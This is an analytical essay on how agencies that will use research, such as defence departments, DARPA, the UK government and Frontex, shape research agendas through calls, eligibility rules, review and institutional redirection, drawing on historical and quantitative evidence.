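# How research agendas change when the eventual operator helps choose what gets funded

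## Where an operator can enter the funding of research

A border authority that pays for research on surveillance wants to know how to detect people sooner, while a researcher who works on migrants' rights may ask whether the authority should detect people this way at all. Both questions concern the same cameras and sensors, and whoever controls the research budget decides how much money goes to each question.

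In many fields, the body that will later use the results now helps decide which projects get funded, and these decisions shape a large part of science. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016), a review of how policy affects what scientists study, describes how most OECD countries moved part of their research money from block grants for universities to competitive grants for single projects. Governments also wrote their own policy goals into the competitions.

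An operator is the agency or company that will use, deploy or sell the technology under study: an army, a border agency, a drug manufacturer, an AI developer. Some operators are also very large funders. The US Department of Defense accounts for about 60% of federal spending on research and development, according to Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*. A field's research agenda is the set of questions it works on, not the answers it reaches. Drift is a change in those questions, or in how researchers frame them, toward what the operator wants to know, compared with what they would have studied without the operator. The term is neutral, since the operator's questions may be better than the ones they replace.

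### From budget to publication

An operator can first enter when a parliament, ministry or company board sets the budget for a subject. It can lobby for its own budget line or, like the Department of Defense, control the money itself. Public budgets record the sums but rarely who asked for them. Budget decisions can also affect fields they were not meant to. Gläser and Laudel cite work on the Netherlands, where the research system had no spare money to protect other fields when priorities changed, and specialties outside the government's list could disappear.

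The funder then publishes a call for proposals, which states the topic, who may apply and how reviewers will judge applications. An operator that drafts the topic can decide much of what gets studied. The US Air Force, for example, has invited firms to develop a durable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft, which leaves little room for other questions about aircraft. Broader calls narrow the field too. *Peer review at the Research Council of Norway*, a critique of a public health programme, argues that the programme's designers reduced the range of questions and methods that reached the expert panels by inviting work within an epidemiological frame. The published call stays on the record, but the drafts and any account of the meeting where a topic was removed usually stay in the funder's files.

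Eligibility rules determine who can apply. An operator could press for a rule that applicants hold a security clearance, or that every project team include a practitioner (someone who works for an operator, such as a border guard or police officer). The aircraft coating call came from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds small firms, so a university law faculty could not have led a project under it. Anyone can read such a rule, but it is hard to tell whom it deterred, because those people never wrote a proposal.

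The next stage is peer review, in which experts in the subject with no stake in the result score the proposals. An operator can enter here by placing its own practitioners among the reviewers or by adding a criterion such as operational usefulness. The choice of academic reviewers also matters. The Norwegian critique treats panel recruitment as a more indirect form of exclusion. Outsiders could learn a good deal from the scores, but funders tend to restrict access to them. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, served as an unpaid special government employee of the Department of Defense to carry out the Air Force study, and one of Howell's co-authors worked for the Air Force.

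An operator can sometimes influence which projects get funded after the proposals have been ranked. In the Air Force programme, the ranking determines the awards, which leaves little room for late intervention. Elsewhere, an official or a board makes the final selection, and an operator with a seat there could pass over a strong project or select a weak one. Anyone with both the ranking and the list of awards could see the discrepancy. Early influence can also be lost around this stage. Gläser and Laudel describe patient groups that had a strong say in the priorities of research programmes but no part in carrying them out, and whose priorities then disappeared.

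Once a project is running, the funder monitors it against milestones and deliverables. *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used, or not, by global health organisations?* draws on interviews with people who produce such models and people who use them. Both groups described users who direct the work by commissioning it. One modeller objected that grant deliverables, fixed in advance, define the research agenda. Another interviewee said, "You follow the donor, you follow the money." Contracts and their amendments show this kind of steering, if the researchers are free to share them.

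Many projects also need something that only the operator has, such as patrol records, platform logs or a trained AI model. The operator can supply it, refuse it or attach conditions. Refusals are harder to trace than written agreements because they may leave only an unanswered email. Sometimes researchers never make a request. Gläser and Laudel report that some avoid fields in which they believe others hold too many intellectual property rights.

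At publication, a sponsor may have a right to read, delay or block the paper. Published statements about the sponsor's role are weak evidence of what it did. In a talk that appears in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, a health researcher at the University of Colorado, described what she and her colleagues heard from lead academic investigators on industry-funded drug trials. All the trials carried statements that the sponsor had no role in design or conduct, yet 92% of the investigators said the sponsor had taken part in the design, and 73% said it had taken part in the data analysis. Internal company documents reveal more than published statements or investigators' accounts. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examines an industry study of secondhand smoke, states that its researchers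 could follow how the industry carried out its efforts only because millions of pages of internal documents had become public.

A firewall is a rule or body that stops whoever pays for research from choosing projects or controlling results. It protects only the stage of the funding process where it applies. For example, independent reviewers cannot score a proposal that the call for proposals ruled out. An operator may take part in one stage or, like Frontex, the European Union's border agency, in nearly all of them.

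### The case for and against letting operators in

Operators know problems that academics may never meet, and they often control the setting in which a study has to take place. *Beyond "Two Cultures"*, a study of partnerships between researchers and a health system, describes a small example in which senior decision-makers came to team meetings with several clear questions. The health system had not yet decided which sites would adopt a change first, and someone suggested choosing sites where the researchers could measure what the decision-makers cared about. Outsiders could hardly have arranged this. Operators can also put results to use. A technology from the Air Force programme enters military service only through a later contract, which only the military can sign.

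An operator has a stake in what the research finds. Among food-industry research projects that *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes, 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% the consumption of highly processed food. The sugar industry similarly funded work that drew attention away from eating less sugar. Its internal documents from 1959 to 1971, which *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* cites, record money for a vaccine against tooth decay and for enzymes that break up plaque. All of these projects may have been competent science, but *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* makes the general point that a sponsor can influence findings through the framing of the question even when the methods meet high standards.

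These examples come from companies with a product to sell. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to public agencies, which have no shareholders but do have missions and budgets to defend.

### Epistemic drift

Aant Elzinga, a professor at the University of Gothenburg, used the term epistemic drift with public agencies in mind. The Swedish state was gaining influence over research agendas in the 1970s and 1980s, and the term describes an accompanying change in researchers' own judgement. Scientists ordinarily assess a problem or a result by the standards of their field, such as whether the method is sound and whether colleagues learn anything new. Under epistemic drift, they start to give more weight to whether the work serves goals set by politicians, administrators or companies.

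Suppose a team publishes a paper on a sensor that detects people in a forest. Specialists would once have asked how the team estimated the error rate. After enough years of funding from border agencies, they may first ask whether a patrol could carry the device, even though nobody has ordered them to. The field's list of topics may look the same as before, but these specialists also referee papers, appoint junior colleagues and score proposals, so their new standard affects which questions the field takes up next.

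Elzinga's later paper, *New Public Management, science policy and the orchestration of university research* (2010), describes one way outside interests gain influence. Governments brought business management methods into universities, strengthened rectors and deans, and gave external stakeholders, including industry, more say at the expense of academic self-government. But Elzinga was wary of nostalgia for a purer past, and sided with historians who reject the idea that academic science in the 1920s and 1930s had no outside purposes.

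Much therefore depends on who the research must be relevant to. *Relevance of what, relevant to whom?* (Välikangas, 2025) sorts 113 academic articles into eight ways of using the word "relevance" and finds that these kinds of relevance are not always compatible. A funder that asks for "societal relevance" does not specify to whom, and a border authority and an asylum lawyer would interpret the requirement differently.

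### Why drift is hard to prove

Drift is hard to establish because nobody can observe the agenda that research would otherwise have followed. Gläser and Laudel see this as a problem for all research on how funding and regulation affect science, because claiming that a rule had an effect implies that a different rule would have produced different knowledge. Missing knowledge tends to be noticed when someone outside research wanted it. In one of Gläser and Laudel's examples, regulators' standards for insecticides focused on the dose of a single chemical that kills a single honey bee. Commercial beekeepers who were losing whole colonies had information that pointed to a different kind of study, but scientists largely ignored it. Elzinga similarly complains that nobody can tell what a science policy did without a precise description of conditions beforehand, and that few governments have made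 a credible attempt.

Researchers also choose their funders. Someone who already works on sensors will apply to a sensor programme, so a count of grants by topic mixes people who changed topic for the money with people who were already working on it. A funder can even shift a whole field by backing researchers whose existing methods suit it, which is called industrial selection. Other applicants change little except the label, which Gläser and Laudel call window dressing. They cite a comparison of national innovation programmes in which Dutch researchers used the money to expand the favoured specialties, while Canadian researchers, whose other funding was tighter, used it to keep their existing work going.

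*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that studies disagree about whether industry skews academic agendas. It also notes that many of these studies depend on surveys or interviews with researchers, who may not notice the outside influences on their own choices.

*Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* distinguishes a shift in the research agenda, which changes the questions researchers ask, from the "funding effect", in which sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor. Bero cites an analysis which found that Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Any one of the exercise studies may be accurate, and one could test it for bias by comparing it with other studies of exercise. Detecting a shift in the agenda would require knowing how many studies of sugar the same scientists would otherwise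 have done.

### Comparisons that help

The simplest way to reduce some of this uncertainty is to compare a field before and after a rule changes. In 2001 the Bush administration limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Gläser and Laudel report that American work in the area declined until 2003, then recovered between 2004 and 2007 because of international collaboration and elite universities with other sources of money. A national count at the end of that period would have missed most of the effect, which was on who could still do the research. A clearer case involves access to materials. After the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with patent holders that loosened the limits on using certain genetically engineered mice, follow-on research increased and became more diverse.

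A before-and-after comparison can mislead badly without a control group. In 1989 Spain introduced pay rises for academics who published enough articles in international journals. Publications rose, and one team credited the scheme. Another team then found a similar rise among researchers the scheme did not cover.

Comparing projects that reached the same funder by different routes also helps. Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which supported some projects that went through peer review and others that did not. Bero told the National Academies workshop that the projects without peer review focused on secondhand smoke and later featured in court cases. None of the peer-reviewed projects, a much larger group, dealt with secondhand smoke. They covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air. Peer review evidently did nothing to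 bring the subject that was awkward for the funders into this larger group. It is unknown what those researchers would have studied with someone else's money.

The Air Force came closest to running an experiment when, around 2018, it began to hold two kinds of competition side by side. In conventional competitions it specified the topic, as with the aircraft coating. In open ones, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Both used the same review process. Howell and colleagues compared firms just above the cut-off for an award with firms just below it, assuming that these firms differed little except in whether they won. Among firms with no earlier award from the programme, winning an open competition raised the chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points and the chance of a patent by 8.9. Winning a conventional competition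 had no positive effect on either, though it made further awards from the same programme more likely.

Open competitions drew younger firms with fewer previous defence contracts. Differences between the applicants might therefore explain some of the gap, but they do not seem to explain all of it. Open awards also had positive effects among firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional topics with looser wording led to more patenting too. Howell and colleagues suggest that open competitions let firms offer technology that the military did not know about, or did not know it could use. That explanation would weaken the argument that operators know best what they need.

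The Air Force funded and judged both kinds of competition, so comparing them tests only the effect of specifying the topic, not the other ways an operator can influence funding. The outcomes measured were contracts, venture capital and patents. Learning whether an operator's choice of topic crowds out research on safety or people's rights would require running the same comparison and counting those studies instead.

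## Writing the call: how defence agencies set the questions

The Navy let outsiders choose research topics before the Air Force did. After Congress created the Office of Naval Research in 1946, university scientists could propose their own projects, and the Navy paid for many with no obvious use at sea. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, half of the office's research money went to non-military work, mostly at universities.

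Scientists had few other places to apply for funding. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the war, wanted a civilian agency for basic science, but Congress argued for years over how to run it. According to the historian Hashimoto, critics complained that a few scientists at elite institutions had controlled wartime research and neglected smaller institutions. The new agency, the National Science Foundation, did not open until 1950. The armed forces supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

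The Navy still chose among the proposals it received, and the services also paid for much directed work. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), which discusses Stuart Leslie's history of MIT and Stanford, lists laboratories that the armed forces set up under university management. MIT's worked on air defence, Berkeley's on nuclear weapons and Stanford's on electronic communications and countermeasures.

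### The Mansfield Amendment

In *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the US Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, wanted civilian agencies to take over more of the support for basic science.

Universities expected little to change. *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, predicted that most of the grants would survive, even though most of the university's $4.2 million in defence contracts paid for "pure research". John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Mansfield that a healthy military programme had to include some relatively basic research. A year later Congress relaxed the rule, after House members objected that narrow readings of relevance were hurting basic science.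 From then on, the Secretary of Defense had only to judge that a project had a potential relationship to a military function.

The clearest change was in how people justified their work. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* describes a review of all current research projects in which the services stressed the need to explain military relevance more carefully. Some of this was probably the same experiments under a new description, as Gläser and Laudel found elsewhere. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, which sides with the scientists who had campaigned against military research, claims a larger effect, with military work either leaving the universities for a time or becoming more obviously military.

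Spending figures cannot show how much effect the amendment had. *DOD basic research*, a 1980 Physics Today article, dates the decline in the Pentagon's support for basic research to 1965, four years before the amendment. It attributes the decline to inflation and academics' hostility to defence contracts during the Vietnam War, as well as to the amendment. By 1980 the Pentagon was holding public meetings to win researchers back.

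Mansfield's rule was meant to reduce science's dependence on the military, but it did so by requiring all research the military still funded to have a military use. A physicist who had once needed only to interest a Navy programme officer now also had to argue that the work was relevant to weapons or operations.

### Did military money divert physics?

Forman thought the diversion had happened long before 1969. His *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), a study of American physics between 1940 and 1960, argued that military money had turned the discipline toward techniques and devices the armed forces could use. He thought physicists were mistaken in believing that they chose their own problems. On this account, the Navy's willingness to accept scientists' own proposals is weak evidence that they set their own agenda, because they had already learned which problems were worth proposing.

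Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied in 1990 that Forman was comparing real physics with an imaginary one. Kevles argued that physics in any period is what physicists do with the money, instruments and problems available to them, so the military could not have diverted it from some undistorted version.

Each side can find some support in the archives. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that supporters of Forman's thesis most often cite. The physicists who built military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions at the time, so it is hard to argue that they abandoned fundamental physics for device work. But Physics Today reports the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that nonlinear optics grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down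 missiles with lasers. In that case, military interest seems to have determined which new field appeared, and the result was good physics. Historians have not reached agreement. An essay in Berfrois, written nearly a quarter-century after the Soviet collapse, describes scholars who "continue to trade barbs" over Forman's word "distorting".

Kevles's objection is strong against the idea that soldiers spoiled a pure science, but weaker against a comparison between funders. If hospitals had paid for 98% of academic physics in 1954, they would have shaped it too, but one could still ask which problems physicists would have studied for hospitals that they did not study for the Navy.

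### What the Navy's oceanographers did not learn

*Science on a Mission* (2021), by the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes, examines how military funding shaped oceanography. The US Navy paid for most research in the field during the Cold War. It wanted to find Soviet submarines and hide its own, and both depend on how sound travels through water. Temperature, salinity and the shape of the seabed all affect that, so the Navy gave oceanographers ships and money to study them.

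Navy-funded oceanographers learned a great deal, including things of no immediate military use. The Navy helped pay for theoretical work on the circulation of the deep ocean. It also paid for *Alvin*, the research submersible from which scientists explored hot springs on the seabed, and the animal communities around them, in the late 1970s. Oreskes does not portray these scientists as servants of the Navy, and many of them considered the arrangement a good bargain.

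The gaps in oceanography were in subjects the Navy had little reason to care about. In Oreskes's account, oceanographers learned much about the sea as a medium for sound and submarines, but much less about the life in it. The Navy also classified detailed maps of the seabed, which kept evidence from geologists trying to work out whether the continents move.

One of these gaps became a practical problem in the 1990s. Oceanographers proposed to track the warming of the sea by sending low-frequency sound across the Pacific and timing its arrival, since sound travels faster in warmer water. Biologists and members of the public asked what the noise would do to whales. Scientists had studied underwater sound for about half a century but could not give a good answer, because hardly anyone had funded work on the question. The Navy had no operational use for such studies and few other funders could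 afford ships, so the work went mostly undone without the Navy having to forbid it.

Marine biology might have remained neglected under civilian funding too, so Oreskes's history cannot show how much of the gap the Navy caused. But it rebuts part of Kevles's objection, because it identifies a specific question about harm that people later needed answered and a funder that had no reason to pay for the answer.

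### The Air Force compares two kinds of call

The Air Force named the product it wanted in its conventional competitions and let firms propose their own in its open ones, which began in May 2018. Because it ran both at once, Howell and colleagues could measure the effect of changing the call, at least for small firms, whereas historians have to infer it.

Regression discontinuity design compares only firms close to the cut-off between winning and losing. This largely avoids the problem that better firms are more likely to win and more likely to succeed anyway, which would have made a simple comparison of winners with losers misleading. Several government experts scored each proposal separately for its technology, its team and its commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores, ranked the proposals and gave awards from the top until the money ran out, so the budget determined the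 cut-off.

The method fails if an official can push a favourite over the award cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious bunching of firms just above it. They also found that 81% of applicants had at least one component score out of keeping with their final result, such as a losing firm that beat a winner on technology, so no single evaluator could easily have rigged the outcome.

The full data cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. The main analysis uses 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. In simplified form, the model is:

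outcome = a + b₁ × (won) + b₂ × (won an open competition) + adjustments for rank, score and topic

Winning a conventional competition had an effect of −8.6 percentage points on later military contracts outside the programme, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of winning an open competition was 20.0 points higher, at 11.4 points.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open competition | Effect of winning a conventional competition |
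|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | +11.4 points | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | No effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 points | No effect |
| More awards from the same programme | No effect | Positive, weakly significant |

These effects are large for the size of the open awards, which were worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for conventional ones. Howell and colleagues warn that the estimate for military contracts is imprecise, but the gap between the two kinds of competition persisted when they changed the sample and the controls.

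Most of the remaining doubt concerns which firms applied. Among the 507 firms that had entered conventional competitions before trying an open one, an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points, with full controls. Howell and colleagues also measured how tightly the Air Force had worded each conventional topic by comparing how similar the submitted proposals were. Firms that won the most tightly worded topics later patented less than comparable losers. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about hidden differences between applicants, about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital would disappear.

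The results suggest that an agency can specify too much. Congress had already acted on a similar view in 2022, when it required every part of the Department of Defense with a small-business research programme to hold at least one open competition a year.

This lesson applies only partly to safety research. A military buyer cannot ask for work on a technology or a hazard it does not know about, so an open call should help with both. But an open competition that lets a firm choose its product still requires it to look for an Air Force customer, and evaluators gave marks for commercial potential. Anduril, a defence technology company, won its first government contract through an open competition in 2019 and went on to win at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. By contrast, a team with evidence that a type of drone is unsafe to deploy would have no product to sell, and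 its most likely customer might not want the evidence.

Opening up the topic of a call also does not change who scores the proposals. Operators have a say in scoring in Minerva, the Pentagon's social science programme, and in European research on border security, so a rights-focused proposal that fits the call could still be rejected at that stage.

### How DARPA turned an ethical question into a measurement

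When a call is specific, it can settle part of an ethical argument before anyone applies. In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, invited bids for a programme on the ethics of autonomous weapons. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) asks for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to behave ethically in it.

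Under the Department of Defense's five existing principles for AI, the technology should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Bidders had to break these principles down into things a computer can observe and score, such as whether a weapon consulted a no-strike list, estimated harm to bystanders or could break off an attack. They also had to build simulated scenes for testing existing software. The scores would help determine readiness levels, like those engineers use to describe how mature a technology is.

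In its call, DARPA assumes that the military will develop autonomous weapons and seeks ways to grade them. It leaves aside whether a machine should select and kill a person at all, which is often the point of disagreement in debates about these weapons. DARPA says it wants grades because quantitative standards "would be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy". The relevant values are those that guide military personnel during operations, and DARPA describes adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work. Bidders could add principles of their own, but DARPA confines the programme to military doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards that researchers can list. The belief that killing by machine violates human dignity would be hard to express as a readiness level.

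The targets narrow the question further. DARPA wanted each benchmark to handle 80% of test cases in the first year and 95% in the second. It also set targets for repeatability, which it defines as how often a benchmark returns the correct level. But in its worked example, repeatability is 60% if 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, whether or not that score is correct, so a benchmark that approved the same unlawful strike every time would score 100%. Results on these measures help decide whether a team keeps its funding, so a team that concluded ethical readiness can't be measured would have little to submit.

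DARPA arranged for an outside group of specialists in ethical, legal and social questions to comment on the scenarios, benchmarks and test results. It promised to review the group's input, but did not promise to follow it. DARPA judged bids on technical merit, then relevance to its mission, then cost, with no separate criterion for the quality of the ethical reasoning.

The seven contractors DARPA (2024) named that December included Lockheed Martin, Saab and a research centre of RTX, all part of groups that make weapons. These companies may eventually have to pass the kind of test they are helping to design. Another contractor, CoVar, received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The only university among the seven was the University of New South Wales, which is working with Arizona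 State University, as ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports.

There is still a reasonable case for the programme. If armed forces are going to field autonomous weapons, their testers need a way to reject bad ones, and a general argument against such weapons will not help them judge which of two drones is more likely to hit a school. DARPA required test software whose workings outsiders can inspect, and it plans to make the tools public. T. J. Klausutis, the programme's manager, admitted that "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". But Klausutis also said that DARPA intends to lead the national conversation on the ethics of these weapons. If it succeeds, most researchers in the area could end up working on a question that began as one agency's technical requirement.

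### The British government redirects an institute

A government can also change the purpose of a whole institution instead of writing a call. The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as Britain's national institute for data science and added AI to its remit two years later. It worked mainly on health, the environment and national security, with a growing interest in responsible AI and ethics. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to its chair asking the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first. BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) reports that Kyle made further government investment depend on the institute carrying out this change, and suggested a change of leadership.

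The letter left little room for a separate civilian agenda. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus. It also reports that by that autumn the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction.

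Not all 78 can be attributed to Kyle. In April, three months before Kyle's letter, the institute's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said that it would keep 22 of its 104 projects. A 2024 review by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the institute's main public funder, had already found that its governance needed to change, and 93 members of staff had signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leaders. Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025), a record of a House of Lords debate in May, includes a complaint that at least 21 projects were closing and that three of the four science and innovation directors had resigned. The government answered that the institute was an independent organisation and was handling the changes internally.

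The total also combines projects that ended early with projects that had finished or moved elsewhere, so it does not show how much work on ethics or rights the institute dropped. The change in the remaining work is easier to see. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes a new mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks, and closer work with the defence and security services on subjects such as sensing and threat assessment. Environmental research continued, but its stated aim became a "sovereign capability" for forecasting. The board also hired Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commander, to advise it on supporting the government's defence and intelligence ambitions.

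Ministers defended the change partly as a way to give the institute more focus. In a written answer that September, the minister Lord Vallance said that the institute still had to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects" and that the reforms would deliver more value for the public (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Kyle wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. The government had also just committed to a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035. Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of Palantir, a supplier of software to the armed forces, told the BBC that the shift was a good idea.

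The institute's leaders agreed to it in August. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* quotes their reply, in which they called it "our duty" to use the institute's abilities to protect the country "at this time of national need". They set up a working group with government officials that would meet regularly. Work on health and the environment would continue where it supported the government's missions and the aims of other funders. The leaders may not have agreed freely. Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw funding unless the institute did more defence research, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

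Others had little sympathy for the staff. An article in UnHerd (2025) cited long-standing criticism that the institute had achieved little for British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major developments, and it attributed the protests to people whose projects were losing money. If that criticism is fair, the institute needed reform, but the reform could equally have prioritised health rather than defence.

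In April 2026 a midterm review panel endorsed the new direction. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the panel found the institute's science excellent but its strategic alignment and value for money unsatisfactory. The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also told the institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, which could give researchers without a stake in defence some influence over how the institute pursues that mission.

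The Alan Turing Institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head* that Williamson thinks national resilience should now be the main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation. He also wants Britain to have some AI that no foreign government or company can switch off, and suggested that the institute could build small, nationally owned models for start-ups.

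By 30 November 2026 reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money at the Alan Turing Institute, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). Some rights-focused research has survived. The institute's website lists work on children's rights in the development and governance of AI alongside the new mission to protect infrastructure.

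## A border agency at every stage of European security research

Armed forces usually fund research from their own budgets, but a civilian science programme pays for much of the research on border control in the European Union. The border agency Frontex has gained a say in that research through an agreement with the European Commission, the EU's executive.

The programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027. Some of its grants, such as those from the European Research Council, fund projects that researchers devise themselves and reviewers judge on academic excellence alone. Its civil security part is closer to the US Air Force's conventional competitions. The Commission publishes a list of topics, with a budget for each and a description of the results it wants. Universities, companies and public authorities then apply in consortia.

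Frontex supports national border forces and has its own standing corps. It is also an obvious subject for research on migrants' rights. Its director, Fabrice Leggeri, resigned in 2022 after investigations into the agency's involvement in illegal pushbacks, in which border guards force asylum seekers back before they can apply for protection.

### The 2020 agreement

Leggeri had signed the agreement with the Commission's home affairs department in February 2020. According to the *EU research* page on Frontex's website, the agency helps the department decide what calls for proposals should cover, evaluate the proposals, monitor projects and use their results.

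*Security knowledges* (2023), by Bruno Oliveira Martins of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes programming in more detail. Frontex identifies research that would fill gaps in areas such as surveillance, cybersecurity and biometrics (the automated recognition of faces, fingerprints and other features), then turns those gaps into requirements for researchers to meet. A gap here is something border forces cannot yet do, so a lack of knowledge about what happens to people after a drone has spotted them would not obviously count.

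The *Terms of Reference* agreed between the European Commission and Frontex also provide for experts to assess running projects and advise on their progress, spending and likely operational impact. In January 2021, for example, Frontex joined Commission officials and national authorities to review ARESIBO, a €7 million project on augmented reality and unmanned vehicles for border surveillance. Frontex also agreed to use research results to plan its future capabilities, and those plans help determine the content of later calls.

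Frontex's role in evaluating proposals is much less clear. Formally, independent experts score the proposals, and money normally goes to the highest-ranked ones. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), which manages grants for the Commission, signs the contracts. EU law allows the Commission to delegate some of this management to Frontex, but according to a note in the terms of reference, the Commission does not do so.

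Denis Destrebecq, who heads Frontex's research and technology sector, nevertheless listed "support the evaluation of project proposals" among its tasks in a presentation to applicants, *Horizon Europe Infoday 2025*. That could mean that Frontex staff score proposals, sit in on the experts' discussions or brief the experts on what border forces need. Neither Destrebecq nor the agency's website explains which. These documents suggest that Frontex has some part in selection, but none shows a Frontex official scoring a particular proposal, so they do not support the claim that Frontex decides what gets funded. To establish its role, outsiders would need to know who took part in each evaluation, in what role and for which employer.

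### Six border topics

The calls are public. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 6. Civil Security for Society* (2025), adopted that December, contains six border topics worth €51.33 million in total.

| Topic | Call | Budget (€ million) | Required paid partners | Topic text asks proposals to address Frontex's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border surveillance | 2026 | 12 | Two border or coast guard authorities | Yes |
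| Easier and more accessible border crossings | 2026 | 8 | Two border or coast guard authorities | Yes |
| Reliability of age tests | 2026 | 1.33 | Two border or coast guard authorities | No |
| Border management that promotes fundamental rights | 2027 | 8 | Two border, coast guard or customs authorities | No |
| Digital travel credentials | 2027 | 8 | Two border or coast guard authorities | Yes |
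| Threats and smuggled goods in cargo | 2027 | 14 | Two customs authorities | No |

In every case the two authorities must come from different countries. In three of the four technology topics, which have more than half of the money, the Commission expects proposals to address Frontex's priorities from the design phase onwards. In the fourth, on cargo, it asks applicants to follow customs policy instead.

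The rights and age-test topics contain no such expectation, but they differ less from the others than the table suggests. In its introduction to all six topics, the Commission asks projects to contribute "primarily" to Frontex's Capability Roadmap, a long-term plan that the agency draws up with member states. Applicants must explain how their proposals fit this plan, even under the rights topic. In the same introduction, however, the Commission names the protection of fundamental rights as one of the capabilities it wants to develop.

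The Commission keeps Frontex away from applicants while they write their proposals. The agency may not give guidance on proposals or help prepare them, and Destrebecq told applicants that it could not, or need not, join their consortia or advisory boards. This is a sensible guard against favouritism, since a company that Frontex had coached would have an unfair advantage. It does not reduce the agency's influence over the research question, because every applicant can read the roadmap. Once a project is running, Frontex may observe its trials and demonstrations.

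Outsiders can learn little about how the wording of the topics is decided. European Commission officials draft the topics and send them to member states for discussion. The Commission marked a June 2025 draft as intended only for its recipients and possibly confidential. Martins calls the process "widely opaque", although Frontex has confirmed that it contributes to it.

The Commission also writes rights into the technology topics. In the one on easier border crossings, it asks for systems that work for families, disabled people and travellers with few digital skills, and that carry less risk of bias. Its claim about rights in the surveillance topic is more debatable. According to *Advanced border surveillance and situational awareness*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, better surveillance "must better safeguard and promote fundamental rights and EU values". It could do so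 by helping a patrol find a sinking boat sooner, but the same sensors could also help a patrol find a boat and push it back. A rights researcher would want to investigate which happens more often, but the Commission lists better protection of rights among the results it expects.

### Rights research with border guards as partners

The rights topic for 2027 offers €8 million, probably for two projects. It is an open topic, which means the Commission sets the outcome and applicants choose the methods, as defined in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction*. The outcome here is "improved border management solutions" that protect the rights of both EU citizens and foreigners.

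That leaves room for useful work. A consortium could design a face-matching system that stores less personal data, or test whether an automated gate wrongly stops some ethnic groups more often than others. The Commission asks applicants to take account of migrant status, disability, race and other differences when they test their tools. The rules require two authorities to take part in the project but not to lead it, so a university or a rights organisation could do so.

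Other questions don't fit the funding requirements well. The Commission expects projects to reach technology readiness levels 4 to 5, which roughly means that researchers have tested a working technology in a laboratory or a realistic setting. Applicants must also describe how others might develop or use the results. A legal study of whether a kind of surveillance should exist at all has no prototype to test, and its authors may not want anyone to use the technology.

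The partner rule is a bigger obstacle. A team that wants to study pushbacks needs two border, coast guard or customs authorities to join as paid partners, though they need not come from the countries under study. An authority that dislikes the question can decline, and without two such partners the proposal is ruled ineligible before any expert reads it. Other EU grants, including those of the European Research Council, do not have this condition, so a team without these partners can still seek EU funding, but not under the one border topic devoted to rights.

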